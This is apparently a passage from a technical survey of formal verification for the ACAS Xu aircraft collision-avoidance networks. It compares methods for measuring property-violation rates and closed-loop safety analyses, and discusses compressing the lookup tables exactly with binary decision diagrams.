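| Radius | Zonotopes | With constraints | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
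| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The constrained zonotopes give tighter bounds on small boxes, and QEBVerif gives tighter bounds from radius 13 up. At radius 19, both zonotope bounds vary by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although rounding to fewer bits should cause larger errors. Those bounds therefore consist almost entirely of relaxation error, which can't cancel because the two networks are bounded separately.

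Even a width of 1.4 exceeds the whole score range that Paulsen and colleagues give, so none of these averages is tight enough to show that a compressed network gives the same advice. But they all come from a single pass, and plain zonotopes took about two milliseconds per problem, so a verifier would have time to split the boxes many times.

### How much of the region violates φ2?

A verifier can report a property as "violated" because of a single input point. φ2 fails on 34 of the 36 networks in the 2017 selection, and a designer would want to know how much of the input region it fails on. ReluVal's maps of violating ranges show this when one input varies. For a full box, researchers compute the *violation rate*, the share of the box's volume in which the property fails.

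Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, describe a method called ProbabilityBounds that tightens a lower and an upper bound on the violation rate. It computes CROWN bounds on many boxes at once. If the property is violated everywhere in a box, the method adds the box's probability to the lower bound, and if the property holds everywhere in the box, it subtracts that probability from the upper bound. It then bisects the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable ones.

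For example, suppose the output is x + y, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1.4. Cutting the input square into 16 equal boxes gives ten safe boxes, one that violates the property everywhere and five undecided ones. The violation rate is therefore between 6.25% and 37.5%, and the true rate is 18%.

ProVe_SLR, which Marzari and colleagues presented in 2023, uses the same kind of search with symbolic linear relaxation, but continues until it has the exact rate. Some box always straddles the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, so "exact" presumably means exact down to some smallest box. Boetius and colleagues compared the two methods on φ2:

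| | N(4,3) | N(4,9) | N(5,8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProbabilityBounds, after 10 s | 0.17–2.92% | 0–3.31% | 0.90–4.13% |
| ProbabilityBounds, after 1 min | 0.61–2.26% | 0–1.55% | 1.55–3.10% |
| ProbabilityBounds, after 1 h | 1.12–1.75% | 0.08–0.29% | 1.97–2.57% |
| ProVe_SLR, exact rate | 1.43% | 0.15% | 2.20% |
| ProVe_SLR, time | 8 h 46 min | 12 h 21 min | 4 h 35 min |

The exact rates all lie within the bounds, which is some evidence that both programs are correct. ProbabilityBounds ran on an older desktop without a GPU, while ProVe_SLR's times come from its developers' more powerful machine. For most purposes, getting a guaranteed range in a minute is more useful than waiting half a day for the exact figure.

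A third tool, ε-ProVe, uses sampling to compute an upper limit that is correct with 99.9% confidence. It took 57 to 65 seconds on N(4,3) and N(5,8). ProbabilityBounds had tighter limits on both networks after ten seconds, and its limits are certain. ε-ProVe did better on N(4,9), where violations are rarest, with a limit of 0.73% after 20 seconds.

Measuring violations takes far longer than finding one, which took α,β-CROWN about a third of a second on most networks in the 2026 competition.

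#### Inputs that aren't equally likely

These rates are calculated as if every point in the box were equally likely, which is not true of real encounters. ProbabilityBounds also accepts other distributions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution and looks for large boxes, or "hulls", that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The method samples the network, keeps mainly the points near the boundary between safe and unsafe outputs, and fits a regression tree to them. The tree's cuts tend to follow the boundary, which bisection ignores. CROWN then checks each piece, so the sampling affects the speed but not the soundness.

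On nine ACAS Xu networks, the resulting bounds on the probability that φ2 holds were 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points apart, after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, an earlier method based on star sets, left gaps of 4.6 to 12 points and took longer on every network. The hull method had the better lower bound on all nine, but ProbStar had the better upper bound on eight, so combining their bounds makes sense. On N(3,1), for instance, the combined bounds show that the probability of a violation is between 3.1% and 7.7%.

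Li and colleagues also report that a basic branch-and-bound method, for which they cite Boetius and colleagues, timed out after two hours on all nine networks. Li and colleagues' version always bisects the longest side of the box, whereas Boetius and colleagues estimated which cut would help most, so the timeouts are little evidence of how well ProbabilityBounds can perform. The two groups' figures also aren't comparable, because the networks and input distributions differ.

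(Li and colleagues describe φ2 as requiring that COC not have the *lowest* score. This is probably a slip, because COC should nearly always have the lowest score when the intruder is as far away as in φ2, and the property would then fail almost everywhere.)

### Why φ1 to φ10 don't keep aircraft apart

Each of the ten properties constrains a single advisory, but a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. φ3, for example, only requires some kind of turn, so a system that alternated between strong left and strong right every second would satisfy it even though the ownship would fly almost straight. The aircraft in φ3 are also less than a second apart, and in one second a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 30 feet.

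*Closed-loop* verification covers the whole encounter. It starts with a set of possible positions, headings and speeds, and repeats these steps for every second of flight:

1. Bound the scores of the current network over the whole set.
2. Keep every advisory that could have the lowest score somewhere in the set.
3. For each of these advisories, compute a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach during the next second.
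4. Check whether any of these states is a collision.

Loose bounds are a bigger problem here than in a single query. They can make an advisory seem possible when the network would never give it, so the verifier must then follow an encounter that cannot happen. Each such error also enlarges the sets for later seconds.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports closed-loop safety proofs for two open-source systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. These systems, inspired by early versions of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, were used as stand-ins because some of the real systems were not public.

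#### Forwards from first contact

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, applied the forward method to the ACAS Xu networks, using symbolic intervals to bound the scores. They made these assumptions:

- Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so only the five networks for τ = 0 matter.
- The ownship flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600, and the intruder never turns.
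- The encounter begins when the intruder comes within sensor range, at 8,000 feet, with COC as the current advisory.
- A collision means coming within 500 feet, and the analysis covers 20 seconds.
- Each advisory takes effect one second after the measurements it is based on.

Their method covers every instant, not just one per second. Two aircraft closing at 1,300 feet per second can cross the entire 1,000-foot collision circle in 0.8 seconds, so checks one second apart can miss the crossing.

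Clavière and colleagues could not prove the system safe from every starting state, and the assumptions alone make such a proof impossible. In an exactly head-on encounter, the aircraft would meet after about six seconds, and the ownship flies straight for the first second. Even if it then holds a strong turn, it passes about 485 feet from the intruder, just inside the collision circle. No network could avoid this, so a failed proof in this setting does not necessarily count against the networks. The analysis can still identify starting states from which the aircraft are certain to stay apart.

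#### Backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions. They also assumed an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, but let both aircraft have any constant speed in the networks' operating range. They assumed perfect sensors and an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and immediately. The encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which leaves at least 25 seconds to react, so late detection can't explain a collision.

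Their model rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before running the network, so every state in a grid cell gets the same advisory. Running the network once per cell therefore replaces all the symbolic bounds, whatever the network's size.

The method divides all possible collisions into small sets. For each set, it computes exactly which states could have led there one second earlier, and keeps the cells in which one of the networks gives the advisory needed to get there. It repeats this until no earlier states remain, which means those collisions can't happen, or until the aircraft are out of range, which means it has found a complete path to a collision.

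A path found this way may exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also let the aircraft collide. This result is stronger because the analysis assumes no sensor noise, no pilot delay and an intruder that doesn't turn, all of which make collisions easier to avoid, though the same assumptions would weaken a proof of safety. Bak and Tran also proved safety for a narrower range of ownship speeds, but only for the system with rounding and only at the one-second intervals when they checked for collisions.

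The collisions are a fault of the benchmark networks, not necessarily of the lookup tables or the standardized system. They also show that φ3 and φ4 guarantee little, since both properties hold on all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues selected for them, including all five that the system uses when the aircraft are at the same altitude.

### Compressing the tables exactly

Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the lookup tables exactly with *binary decision diagrams*, rather than approximating them with networks. Such a diagram represents a yes-or-no function as a series of tests on single bits, and it stores identical parts only once. For example, the diagram for "y and (x or z)" tests y first. If y is false, the result is false and the other two bits don't matter.

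Each state in the tables becomes a string of 30 bits, which the diagram maps to an advisory. Neighbouring states usually have the same advisory, so many parts of the diagram are identical. The diagram's size also depends on the order in which it tests the bits. For one of the five tables, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

| For one previous advisory | Size | Average time per advisory on a desktop |
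|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 944 MB | 123 µs |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.5 µs |

Together, the five diagrams take up about 12 MB, a tenth of the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues gave as a practical target. The networks are smaller, but they often disagree with the tables when a turn is needed. Correcting them with pieces of the original table would raise their size to at least 65 MB, according to Boniol and colleagues.

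Checking a property is also simpler. The verifier builds a diagram of all states that meet the property's input conditions but get a forbidden advisory. If the diagram is empty, the property holds. Otherwise, every state in it is a counterexample. The check involves no relaxations or rounding errors. The conditions can also relate inputs to each other, for example by requiring the intruder to be no faster than the ownship, which an input box cannot express.

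For a single intruder, this makes the diagrams a better choice than the networks for reproducing the tables. It is less clear that they would be safer in flight, because they round to the nearest grid point, as the tables do, and the single network from 2016 did better than its table in simulations. Exact checks of φ1 to φ10 also don't cover whole encounters, although Bak and Tran's backward search should work with the diagrams too, since it only needs the advisory for each grid cell.

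The diagrams also omit the scores, which ACAS Xu needs in order to weigh several intruders against each other. Boniol and colleagues estimate that storing them would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The approach also requires a complete table to compress, which developers of image classifiers or driving networks don't have.
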